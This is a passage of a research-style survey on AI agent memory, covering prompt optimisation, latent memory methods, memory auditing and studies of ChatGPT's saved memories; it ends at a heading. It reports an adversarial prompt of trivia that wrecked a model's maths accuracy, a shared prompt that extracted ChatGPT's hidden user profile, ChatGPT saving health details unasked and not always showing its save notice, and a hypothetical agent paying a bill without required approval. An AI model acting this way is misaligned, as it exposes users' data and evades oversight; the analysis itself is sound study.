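In each round, the software runs the current prompt on a small batch of tasks. It records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any written feedback, such as an error message from a program. A language model reads these records, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, the software tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. The next prompt to improve is picked at random from those that are best on at least one task, favouring those that are best on many. When the software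 always chose the prompt with the best average, it tended to get stuck after an early success.

One system answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice. Its starting prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to write a query. GEPA's version adds an instruction to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. The lesson fits in a sentence or two, which a developer can read and disagree with.

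Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, using Qwen3 8B for both. GRPO is a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts a task several times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. GRPO used 24,000 attempts for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions needing several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
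| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did better on five of the six benchmarks and used about a sixth as many attempts on average. The paper's claim of up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. GEPA used most of its attempts to compare finished prompts, and only 79 to 737 per benchmark as material for rewriting them.

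GRPO gained only one point on HotPotQA after 24,000 attempts, so a better training setup might have narrowed the gap. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA for the main comparison but report a similar result with full fine-tuning. The results on five of the benchmarks also don't establish that text is better for skills in general, because in tasks like the second Wikipedia search, one piece of advice covers many cases. GRPO won in competition mathematics, where it is harder to write down what a good solver does. But AIME-2025 has just 30 problems, so GRPO's six-point lead amounts to about two of them.

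The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points, whereas an adapter trained for Qwen3 8B would not work with GPT-4.1 Mini.

A readable prompt can still have effects its reader wouldn't expect. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems. The resulting prompt mentioned that honey never spoils, that the Nile is over 6,650 kilometres long, and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. It cut accuracy from 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model began copying the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

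### ReasoningBank: strategies from successes and failures

GEPA improves a prompt before an agent starts work, whereas the agent in *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collects lessons as it goes. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing a correct answer, and then writes several notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. The lesson is a strategy to repeat if the agent succeeded, or a mistake to avoid if it failed. For the next task, the software finds relevant notes by comparing embeddings and adds them to the agent's instructions.

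Reflexion's notes mostly helped an agent repeat the same task, whereas these are meant to apply to new tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on WebArena, a set of simulated websites including a shop and a discussion forum.

| Model | No memory | Records of past attempts | Routines from successes | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
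| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agents also needed fewer steps, 8.3 instead of 9.7. These comparisons show that general lessons help more than stored records, but they don't include an agent that learned the same lessons through training.

ReasoningBank adds new notes without removing old ones, so a wrong lesson stays in the store. If the judge model lacks the rule about Dana and labels an unapproved payment a success, the software could save skipping approval as a strategy and retrieve it for the next large bill.

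### Which lessons belong in weights?

The comparisons are roughly consistent with using text for specific facts that may change and for lessons drawn from a few examples, and using weights for broad skills and habits that would take too long to spell out. The evidence for the uses of text is much stronger.

Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues supports the point about few examples. They invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions and gave the model worked examples, either in its input or as training data. Putting the examples in the input generally worked better when there were few of them. Adding more to the input made little difference, while fine-tuning kept improving with more examples. An office with one instruction from a manager has few examples, unlike one with ten thousand correctly processed invoices.

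The best evidence for putting broad skills in weights is that models need some of those skills to use notes. Instruction tuning made notes easier to use, and Reflexion's notes did nothing for a weak open model, which lacked an ability that no prompt could have supplied. It is less clear that an agent should train its own weights as it works. Lin and colleagues argue that it should, because it is hard to retrieve the right text for tasks like coding and reasoning. But they tested only facts, for which they accept that retrieval is the natural solution today. GEPA and ReasoningBank suggest that agents can write down at least some of what they learn from practice.

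Record-keeping is another reason to store changeable facts as text. *Learning to Remember*, a survey by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), rates memory outside the model as the strongest for tracing sources, controlling access and logging deletions. It rates memory inside the model as the weakest for auditing and deletion, and notes that the part that needs changing is harder to find there.

*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two trained modules hold stable knowledge and a separate store holds facts that may change. Training the system takes about 1,800 GPU-hours, but adding a fact afterwards requires no training. A small network decides how much to rely on each trained module. The researchers keep the fact store out of this network's control because the store may be empty during training, and the network would then learn to ignore it.

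The system would still handle the office's rule badly. It stores questions with their answers, and when a new question is close enough to an old one, it copies the stored answer word for word. It could answer "Who approves invoices over 5,000 euros?" But Thursday's bill doesn't come with that question, so the agent has to work out for itself that 6,200 euros is over the limit.

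## 2023–2026: compressed and latent memory as rivals to text

An agent can also store the rule about Dana as a set of vectors, without writing a sentence or changing the model's weights. Since 2023, researchers have tried several ways to give pretrained language models this kind of latent memory. They consider ordinary language wasteful for a machine that computes with vectors.

### What a model loses when it writes something down

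*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects the main complaints about text. Many words in a sentence only keep it grammatical and connected to the sentences around it. To write, a model has to convert its internal state into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can lose fine detail. It produces these tokens one at a time and has to run the whole network again for each one.

A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, because $2^{17}=131{,}072$. A hidden vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each has a raw size of 131,072 bits, about 7,700 times as many.

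But the model computes that vector from its input and its weights, so any information the vector contains about the office was already in one of them. If the software keeps Monday's conversation, the model can read it again and compute the same vectors. Writing loses detail when the agent keeps only a short note, or when the original wasn't text, such as a photo of an invoice.

The model must also be able to use the bits, and NextMem wastes many of them. It stores a passage as 15 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 123 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Zhang and colleagues tried it on a 190-word paragraph, which takes up about 1.2 kilobytes as text. Although the vectors had about 100 times as much space, converting them back into words turned an electric violin into an electric bass and a cat into a bunny. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 hardly changed how well the system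 could rebuild a passage, so most of the raw capacity was not useful.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, use a standard result from information theory to show what happens when a memory is too small:

$$P_{\text{error}}\;\ge\;\frac{H-B-1}{\log_2 N}$$

$H$ is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, $B$ is the number of bits the memory can hold, and $N$ is the number of possible answers. If the office agent has to recall a supplier's code, and 1,024 codes are equally likely, then $H$ is 10, and with a 4-bit memory the agent will be wrong at least (10 − 4 − 1) / 10 = 50 percent of the time. An agent that doesn't know which of 1,000 suppliers will send a bill on Thursday needs to store all their codes, which takes 10,000 bits.

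This limit applies equally to sentences and vectors. A memory that is too small will always cause errors, but a model may also misread a larger one.

### The cost of storing vectors and of rereading text

The simplest latent memory is a saved KV cache. For a large model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes per number, a note file of 2,000 tokens needs

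$$2\times 80\times 8\times 128\times 2\times 2{,}000 = 655{,}360{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

The first factor of 2 is for keys and values, which are counted separately. The result is about 655 megabytes, roughly 82,000 times the size of the text, which takes up about 8 kilobytes. For a million users, the caches would take up 655 terabytes, more than six times as much as a 100-megabyte adapter for each user.

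Compression shrinks the cache, but leaves it much larger than the text. Colaco and Lahjouji list methods that shrink it by up to about 8 times by keeping only the most useful entries, and others that shrink it by up to about 5 times by storing each number in fewer bits. Even if the two savings multiplied, the cache for the note file would still need 16 megabytes, about 2,000 times the size of the text. It is also unclear how the errors of the two methods combine. According to Colaco and Lahjouji, many methods that seem almost lossless on summaries do much worse when the model has to retrieve specific facts or combine several of them.

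In return, the model doesn't have to process the words again. In *MEMORILLA*, Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues (2026) measured the time saved by giving an 8-billion-weight model on one GPU 16 vectors that represent the documents instead of the full text. With one 250-token document, an answer took 749 milliseconds from the text and 740 from the vectors. With 512 documents, or about 128,000 tokens, it took 19.9 seconds from the text and still 739 milliseconds from the vectors.

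At that rate, reading a 2,000-token note file would add about 0.3 seconds at most. The test also didn't let the model reuse a cache between questions, which would have made reading the text faster. Latent memory therefore saves a lot of time on large collections that the model would otherwise read in full, but little on one manager's notes.

### Gist tokens and AutoCompressors

A smaller latent memory needs training. Gist tokens, introduced in 2023, are extra tokens placed after an instruction in the model's input. During training, a mask prevents the tokens that follow them from attending to the instruction. If the instruction is the rule about Dana, the tokens of Thursday's bill can attend to the gist tokens but not to the rule, so the model can decide correctly only if the gist tokens carry the rule's content. Training adjusts the model until they do. The software then stores the keys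 and values for those few gist tokens instead of the rule.

AutoCompressors extend the idea to long documents. The model reads one segment at a time and produces a few summary vectors for each. When it reads a new segment, it also receives the vectors from all earlier segments in place of their text. Developers have to fine-tune the language model to write and read these vectors.

A third method, ICAE, leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a copy with a LoRA adapter to turn a passage into vectors that the original model can read. Zhang and colleagues tested a version with 128 vectors. It correctly answered 85.7 percent of questions about Wikipedia passages from HotpotQA, compared with 93.5 percent for a model that read the passages as text. On LongMemEval's conversations, ICAE scored 49.7 percent, compared with 69.7 percent for text. ICAE ran on an older model than the text version,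 which may explain part of the gap.

Colaco and Lahjouji describe a detailed study that found a similar pattern in gist compression. Gist compression worked almost as well as full text for questions about long documents, but it failed systematically when the model had to recall exact content, especially surprising content. An office's approval limit, for example, is both exact and hard to guess. The study also found that averaging neighbouring vectors often did about as well as trained gist tokens on long inputs, which suggests the training added little there.

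### One vector for each photo or sentence

In *One Token per Multimodal Evidence*, Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2026) compressed each image or piece of text into a single vector. They trained a small model to produce these vectors. A larger model with frozen weights then answered each question using the five vectors that best matched it. The table shows F1 scores (word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) on WebQA, which has questions about both images and text. The comparison system searched with Nemo, an embedding model, and gave the larger model the original images and text.

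| Questions about | Vectors: F1 | Vectors: input tokens | Originals: F1 | Originals: input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 69.4 | 82 | 53.0 | 1,885 |
| Text | 30.7 | 84 | 48.6 | 629 |

The vectors did better than the originals for images and much worse for text. An image takes up hundreds of input tokens, and several can overload an older model like the one in this test, whereas a sentence is already compact. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a vector takes up more storage than the short text it replaces, so the method saves storage only for images. They had also trained the compressor on WebQA but had not given the larger model similar training on the originals.

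### Cartridges: training a cache for one set of documents

Cartridges, a method published in 2026, replaces a full KV cache with a much smaller one whose entries are learned through training. A developer trains one cache in advance for each set of documents. The software loads that cache for every question about those documents, and the model reads it through its usual attention mechanism.

Training a cache suits a long manual that many people ask about and that rarely changes, because one training run serves all of them. It suits an agent's notes poorly, because somebody has to train the cache again whenever a fact changes, such as when the approval limit rises to 8,000 euros. The entries also have to be useful for questions nobody has asked yet. Colaco and Lahjouji see this as a weakness of every method that compresses before the question arrives and cannot recover what it left out.

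### Titans, MemoryLLM and M+: memory that changes as the model reads

Other designs update the memory continuously. Titans adds a small network whose weights change as the model reads, and more surprising text changes them more. MemoryLLM keeps a fixed number of memory vectors at each layer of the model and updates them as new text comes in. M+ extends MemoryLLM with a larger store in the computer's main memory and a retriever, trained together with the model, that brings vectors back when they seem relevant. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies all three as parametric memory, although MemoryLLM and M+ store vectors.

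Related models use a simple update known as the delta rule, which shows how such a memory can drift. The memory $S$ returns the product $S\cdot k$ when the model looks something up with a key $k$. To store a new value $v$, the model corrects the memory by the difference between $v$ and what the memory currently returns:

$$S\;\leftarrow\;S+(v-S\cdot k)\,k$$

Suppose $S$ is just two numbers and starts at (0, 0). The agent stores the approval limit of 5 (thousand euros) under the key (1, 0), which changes $S$ to (5, 0). Next it stores a payment period of 2 (weeks) under the key (0.6, 0.8). The memory returns 3 for that key, which is 1 too high, so the update changes $S$ to (4.4, −0.8). The memory now returns the correct payment period, but it gives the approval limit as 4,400 euros. Two numbers could have stored both facts exactly, as (5, −1.25), but the second update corrected only the payment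 period. Real systems have far more numbers and learn keys that overlap less, and some can erase old content selectively. Still, storing the second fact in this example changed the first, which adding a line to a text file wouldn't do.

Researchers have mostly tested exact recall on other models, such as Mamba, that compress everything they read into a fixed-size state. Colaco and Lahjouji report that these models lag behind ordinary transformers at copying text from much earlier in their input and recalling facts from it. A fixed-size state also can't hold an unlimited number of exact facts.

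Agents may update their memory hundreds of times, but Colaco and Lahjouji found that researchers almost never measure the effects of repeated compression. They predict that errors grow faster with each round when material is permanently discarded, but hardly grow when the system can return to the original. An agent that keeps summarising its own text summaries also loses details. If each round kept 98 percent of the facts, only 36 percent would remain after 50 rounds. MemGPT limits this loss by keeping the original messages.

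### NextMem: vectors that turn back into text

Zhang and colleagues designed NextMem for agents that need to remember exact facts, so they trained it to reproduce its input. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model, with two LoRA adapters, one for writing vectors and one for reading them. In the first stage of training, the model learned to repeat a passage after a special marker. In the second, a single vector replaced the first 16 tokens of the passage, and the model still had to reproduce those tokens. Then two vectors replaced the first 32 tokens, and so on up to 15 vectors for 240 tokens. When the researchers replaced all 240 tokens at once, the reconstruction score on one dataset was 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the gradual method.

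They then tested whether Qwen3-8B could answer questions from the stored passages. It received the relevant passage each time, so the test measured storage and not search. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model accepted.

| Dataset | Vectors fed directly to the model | Vectors turned back into text first | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51.8 | 80.7 | 93.5 |
| SQuAD | 32.2 | 75.7 | 93.4 |
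| LoCoMo | 28.7 | 54.1 | 69.9 |
| LongMemEval | 19.7 | 54.0 | 69.7 |

The vectors worked best when the system turned them back into words, which removes most of the advantage of not processing text. ICAE's vectors were much easier for a model to use directly but reproduced the original text less accurately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a design may have to trade ease of direct use against accurate reproduction.

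NextMem's reconstruction errors increased with the length of the text. A 91-word description of a woman named Alice came back almost unchanged. The reconstruction of a 190-word version changed her city from Los Angeles to San Francisco. A 263-word version, which exceeded the length NextMem was trained on, ended by describing a severe peanut allergy, but the reconstruction stated that she had no dietary restrictions.

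This error would be hard to notice because the sentence is fluent and plausible. Cutting a text file short can remove the allergy, but it doesn't add a statement that contradicts it. A developer can reduce the risk by splitting long passages, but this requires more vectors.

NextMem's vectors can also serve as a search index, but an ordinary embedding model did much better. For LoCoMo questions, the top five results included at least one relevant passage 44 percent of the time with NextMem and 80 percent with the embedding model.

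MemGen, another latent memory for agents, produces vectors while the agent works on a task. One trained component determines when the agent needs memory, and another generates the vectors from the text so far. These vectors may help the agent reason about the task, but Monday's rule would still have to reach the agent as text or through training.

### Memorilla: 16 vectors for each question

Memorilla compresses at the last moment, when the question is already known. A frozen embedding model turns each document, such as one past conversation, into a vector of 2,560 numbers, and the software stores these vectors. When a question arrives, a trained module with 194 million weights reads all the stored vectors and produces 16 new ones, which go into the input of a frozen Qwen3-8B in front of the question. Leaving out some intermediate steps, the module computes

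$$Q=Q_0+\mathrm{attn}(Q_0,z_q), \qquad R=Q+\mathrm{attn}(Q,Z), \qquad M=R\,W$$

$Q_0$ is a set of 16 learned starting vectors, $z_q$ is the embedding of the question, and $Z$ holds the embeddings of all the documents. For each row of $A$, $\mathrm{attn}(A,B)$ computes a weighted sum of the rows of $B$, with more weight on the rows that match it better. The Neural Turing Machine read its memory matrix in much the same way. $W$ converts the result into vectors of the size that Qwen3-8B takes as input.

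The table compares Memorilla with three ways of giving the same model text. All the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | All documents | 50 best-matching passages | Mem0 | Memorilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2 (preferences that users reveal indirectly) | 27.9 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 44.6 |
| PersonalizationV4 (combining facts about a user) | 59.1 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| FactKG (checking claims) | 80.4 | 78.4 | 72.8 | 84.3 |
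| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 52.6 | 55.6 | 44.6 | 57.0 |
| PubMedQA (medical research questions) | 67.0 | 67.0 | 24.0 | 59.0 |

Memorilla did best on four of the five datasets, using 16 vectors in place of hundreds or thousands of tokens. It did worse than plain text on PubMedQA, where the documents for each question total only 324 tokens, so compressing them has little benefit.

The largest gain was on PersonaMem-v2, where preferences can be spread over more than a hundred conversations. In one case, the answer accounted for a user's iron-deficiency anaemia, although the question shared no words with the conversation that mentioned it. A search that retrieves single passages can easily miss such connections.

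### How much of Memorilla's lead came from training?

Fallahpour and colleagues trained the module on millions of general examples and then on the training questions for all eight benchmarks. Qwen3-8B had no such training when it read text, so only the module could learn what correct answers on each benchmark tend to look like.

Their own checks suggest that this matters a lot on FactKG. They trained a variant whose module saw the documents but not the question. It scored 78.7 percent, and its score hardly changed when they replaced all the document vectors with random noise. The trained module had therefore nearly matched the accuracy of the full text (80.4 percent) with no information from the documents. A version of Memorilla itself, trained from scratch with a smaller model, scored 82.6 percent and lost only 5.9 points when its documents were replaced with noise.

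Fallahpour and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on the same questions without any documents. Memorilla beat these adapters on every benchmark, though narrowly on two, so the documents do contribute something. A fairer test of the format would compare Memorilla with a model that is fine-tuned on the same questions and also reads the documents as text.

The text baseline was also weak because Qwen3-8B hardly benefited from reading the documents. It scored 25.6 percent on PersonaMem-v2 with no documents and 27.9 percent with all of them, about 32,000 tokens. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's tests, GPT-5-mini scored 69.8 percent on the same benchmark from the full transcript. The two studies may have scored answers differently, but a stronger model probably gets much more from the text. Mem0 was also at a disadvantage because the model that extracted its facts had only 4 billion weights.

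In tests on novels and film scripts, Memorilla answered "why" and "how" questions better than passage search did, but "who" and "which" questions worse. Fallahpour and colleagues suggest that compression keeps the overall structure of a story but loses specific names. The office agent mostly needs the kind of detail that Memorilla tends to lose, such as who approves an invoice and what the limit is.

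To add a new document, the software only computes one more embedding, which took 23 milliseconds. Developers must first train the module for a particular language model, which takes more computation, and they may have to repeat that training for the next model.

### Do agent products use latent memory?

The agent products whose designs are easiest to examine keep their long-term memory as text. Claude Code, OpenClaw and Letta's agents use files, while Mem0 and Zep store written facts in databases. The overview by Yang and colleagues lists eight latent and parametric methods, all of them research systems, such as Titans and MemGen. It classes MemGPT, Mem0 and Zep, which companies have developed into products, as text-based.

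This doesn't prove that no widely used agent has a latent long-term memory, since a provider could store vectors on its own servers without telling customers. An outside developer would find it harder to build such a memory, because commercial interfaces generally accept text and images but not vectors from a customer's own memory system. The closest common equivalent is prompt caching, but the cache is temporary and the developer still has to keep the text.

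### Keeping the text beside the vectors

An 8-kilobyte note file would add about 0.001 percent to the size of its 655-megabyte KV cache, so deleting the text would save almost no space. Keeping it also lets the agent reread it when the vectors have lost something. Colaco and Lahjouji conclude that the ability to recover discarded material usually matters more than a clever method for choosing what to discard.

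Memorilla would be easy to combine with text search, because its stored vectors are the same kind of embeddings that a vector database uses to find notes. The same store could be used to find notes for the model to read as text and to produce the 16 vectors. On FactKG, only Memorilla correctly answered 15.9 percent of the questions, and only passage search correctly answered another 10.0 percent. A perfect combination would get both groups right, but the software would need a way to choose between the two answers.

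MemoRAG uses memory to guide a search. A model with an overview of all the documents writes clues about what the answer might involve, the software searches for passages that match the clues, and the answering model reads those passages as text. MemoRAG scored 67.9 percent on PersonalizationV4, slightly higher than Memorilla. In that test, however, the model that wrote the clues read the full documents instead of a compressed memory, so the result is mainly evidence that better searching helps.

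Fallahpour and colleagues tested a closer combination of text and latent memory in TextWorld, a set of text games where an agent explores rooms and uses objects to reach a goal. The agent always had the text of its previous turns. Their memory module, Memorilla, added eight vectors in front of that text and recomputed them each turn. They trained the module by reinforcement learning, with the game score as the reward, and kept the language model frozen.

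| What the agent received | Average success rate | Games won in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 18.6% | 25.0% |
| Text and vectors from an untrained module | 15.3% | 22.5% |
| Text and vectors from the trained module | 24.2% | 37.5% |

The vectors helped even though they contained no information missing from the text. With them, the agent was better at avoiding rooms it had already explored. The test set had only 40 games, some of them duplicates, so the last column represents a rise from 10 games to 15. The text-only agent had no training on the games, and Fallahpour and colleagues did not test a simple written list of rooms visited, which might have prevented some of the same wandering.

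A hybrid also has to keep its two copies consistent. If the manager changes the limit in the file to 8,000 euros and the software doesn't recompute the vectors, the model receives the new limit in words and the old one in vectors. If the manager opened the file, she would see only the correct figure.

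## 2024–2026: what people learn from reading an agent's memory

An office can avoid conflicting copies by keeping its agent's memory only as text. Suppose such an office's agent pays a 6,200-euro bill without asking anyone. An auditor opens `approvals.md` and finds the sentence "Invoices over 5,000 euros need Dana's approval." The auditor now knows that the agent had the rule, but can't tell from the file why the payment went through.

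### What an auditor needs besides the file

The auditor has four things to find out, and readable text answers only one of them by itself.

| Question | What the file shows | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| What does the store contain? | The rule about Dana | Nothing, if the file is complete and short enough to read |
| Where did the rule come from? | Nothing, unless the agent noted the source | A log that links each entry to the message behind it |
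| Did the model read the rule? | Nothing | A log of tool calls or of the model's full input |
| Did the rule change what the agent did? | Nothing | Repeated runs with and without the rule |

The sentence would look the same whether the agent copied it from the manager's message, misread a supplier's letter or made it up. The agent can write the source into the note, but a log kept by the software is better evidence because the auditor doesn't have to trust the agent's own account.

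The auditor can check whether the model read the rule by looking for a tool call that opened `approvals.md` before the payment. If there isn't one, the rule was fine and the agent failed to retrieve it. When software retrieves notes automatically, it has to record which ones it put into the model's input.

No log can show whether the rule made a difference. An agent that reads the rule and asks for approval might have asked anyway because the sum was large. The auditor can test this by running Thursday's request many times with the rule in memory and many times without it, changing nothing else:

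$$\text{effect}=P(\text{asks}\mid\text{rule present})-P(\text{asks}\mid\text{rule deleted})$$

If the agent asks for approval in 19 of 20 runs with the rule and 4 of 20 without it, the rule's effect is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. One run of each kind would show little, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The auditor also has to remove every copy of the rule. If a daily log still contains the manager's message, deleting the line from `approvals.md` may change nothing even though the agent relies on the rule. The auditor can also raise the limit to 8,000 euros and see whether the agent pays the 6,200-euro bill without asking. These tests require a saved copy of Thursday's input and access to the same version of the model.

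### What ChatGPT saved about its users

Researchers have been able to read real memory stores because ChatGPT kept its memories as text and users could export them. OpenAI launched the memory feature in 2024 as a list of sentences about the user. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that users could view and delete the entries, and that the entries were not linked to specific conversations. The exported data does link them, because it records each call to ChatGPT's memory tool and the message just before it.

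*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied these exports from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. Sixty-five of the exports contained memories, 2,050 entries in total.

For 96 percent of the entries, the researchers found no request to remember anything in the preceding message. They searched for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", which would miss a request like "From now on, call me Sam". The words they list are all English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same figure, 95.4 percent, with a search that included Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu phrases and allowed for misspellings. They searched 7,051 entries from 766 users in India,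 Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

This finding is consistent with OpenAI's documentation, which warned that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. It fits less well with OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, which describes the saved list as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. Perhaps a plain statement like "I'm vegetarian" was often a strong enough cue.

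Dash and colleagues also looked for sensitive information.

| Kind of information | Share of entries | Share of users with at least one such entry |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names | 28% | 91% |
| The GDPR's special categories, such as health | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information, such as wishes, feelings and beliefs | 52% | 97% |

GPT-4o sorted the entries. When two of the researchers checked 100 of them for personal data, they agreed with each other 88 percent of the time and with the model 74 percent of the time, so the first two rows are approximate. The last row sounds more intrusive than many of its entries are, because it includes any wish, preference or goal, and 73 percent of its entries contained one. Others were more intimate, such as a note that a user feared failure when making career decisions.

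About 35 percent of the users had health information in their ChatGPT memories. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company had trained ChatGPT not to save such sensitive details unless the user asked.

Zaman and Hoque's health figures are harder to interpret. Their classifier, an open Llama model, flagged 41 percent of entries as containing health information but rated 82 percent of all entries as posing no privacy risk, so at least 1,608 entries received both labels. Most of the flagged entries contained details such as age, gender or occupation, which the researchers count as health information when someone gives them to explain a medical question.

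The classifier rated 3.6 percent of memory entries as high or extreme risk, the same share as for whole conversations. These ratings don't support the paper's claim that condensing chats into memories increases the risk. A complete list of a person's memory entries could still identify them more easily than any single entry.

### Did the entries match what people had told ChatGPT?

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each entry with the user's messages and earlier memories. It classified 77 percent of entries as repeating or paraphrasing something in that history, 14 percent as following logically from it, 5 percent as weakly supported, and 4 percent as unsupported. One weakly supported entry was "User likes Nirvana," which ChatGPT saved after a user asked for bands like Nirvana.

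About 185 entries had weak or no support, an average of nearly three per user with memories. Some may still be correct, because users had uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to when it judged the entries.

The paper also reports that 84 percent of memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote, but this figure is less informative. It is the average share of an entry's words that appear in the user's history, and common words would appear there anyway. When the researchers compared entries with only the latest message, the share was 47 percent. Since the history included earlier memories, an entry that repeated an old mistake could have counted as well grounded.

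An entry can be accurate when ChatGPT writes it and misleading later. Zaman and Hoque describe how ChatGPT turned questions about a passing illness into notes about lasting traits, such as that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Without a date on the note, a reader can't tell whether the cough lasted a week or ten years.

### Saved lists and hidden profiles

Both studies covered the saved list, which has been only part of ChatGPT's memory since April 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, objected that he had lost control. He could browse the old list and delete unhelpful notes, but the new feature offered nothing similar.

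He noticed the change when he asked ChatGPT to edit a photo to put his dog in a pelican costume. The picture came back with a sign for Half Moon Bay, where he lives. ChatGPT explained that the sign suited the photo and that he had mentioned being there before. This was plausible, but the model's own explanation doesn't prove that memory caused the sign. Generating several pictures with the memory turned off would have been a better test.

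Willison then used a prompt that another user had shared to make ChatGPT print the information it had stored about him. The result covered his programming interests, his fondness for pelicans and the average length of his messages. It also counted how many recent messages were of "good" or "bad" interaction quality. An investigation by Johann Rehberger suggested that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary like this in ordinary English and inserted it at the start of every new chat, where the user normally didn't see it. Willison had no independent confirmation that the printed copy was complete.

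According to Willison's *Claude Memory*, Anthropic's first memory feature for its Claude chatbot started each conversation with no profile of the user and gave Claude two tools to search past chats when it needed them. The tool calls were visible and the results came from the original conversations instead of a summary, so users had a good way to tell where information came from and whether the model had read it. But there was no short list of what Claude knew, because its store was the user's entire chat history.

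Anthropic soon announced a second feature for business customers, a summary of past chats that they could view and edit. Willison thought the feature looked much more like OpenAI's approach, but he welcomed the chance to edit the summary.

OpenAI replaced the saved list as its main design on 4 June 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*. Entries in the old list went out of date, so ChatGPT now rewrites its memory in the background. For example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to a note that the trip has happened.

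Users can review a summary of this memory, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". A separate feature called Sources can show which chats, files or emails contributed to a response, though it may not show every factor. Users learn more about where a response came from than they did with the saved list, but they can be less sure they have seen everything in the store. Some users can still switch back to the list.

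### Do remembered details change answers?

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts to the same models through APIs, with no user history. When the prompt asked for companies to recommend, Tesla appeared in 93 percent of the API responses and 35 percent of the responses in people's own accounts, and Patagonia appeared in 91 and 37 percent.

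This difference can't be attributed entirely to memory. A chat product also adds its own instructions and may use details such as the user's location, and nobody repeated the prompts in the same accounts with memory turned off.

A second experiment came closer to a deletion test, because only the added text differed. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini each of 514 benchmark questions ten times without a chat history and ten times after chats from simulated users. For 23 percent of the questions, at least one run with a chat history produced a response that appeared in none of the runs without one. Two sets of runs without a history would also differ somewhat, so the added chats account for only part of this difference. Even so, text unrelated to a question can apparently affect the answer, and a person reading the memory would find that effect hard to predict.

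### Stores that nobody checks

Zep calls human review of memory files "mostly theoretical", because agents write the files and people seldom read them. Zep sells a competing product and gives no data, but the small amount of research on users also suggests that such review is rare.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 young adults in China about ChatGPT's memory for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025). Several thought it lasted for only one conversation, and others thought their chats went into the model's training. One was unsure whether a memory feature existed. People with these beliefs have little reason to open a list of saved memories. Reminders may not help much, since Zaman and Hoque found in their own tests that ChatGPT didn't always display its "memory updated" notice when it saved something.

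Users in the two studies had an average of about 32 and 9 entries in ChatGPT's saved list, which take a few minutes to read, so length was not the obstacle. Complete records take much longer. An office agent that handles 100,000 tokens a week produces about 75,000 words, and a manager reading 250 words a minute would need five hours to read them. She could have another model read the log and point out anything suspicious, but she would then depend on that model's judgment.

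Short stores leave things out, and a reader can't see what is missing. Cai and colleagues had Mem0 extract facts from longer and longer sets of joined conversations. As the input grew, Mem0 wrote fewer entries and less text in total, and lost more of the evidence needed to answer questions. If the rule about Dana disappeared this way, the manager would find only correct sentences in the store and no sign that the rule was missing.

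### Notes written by models trained to remember

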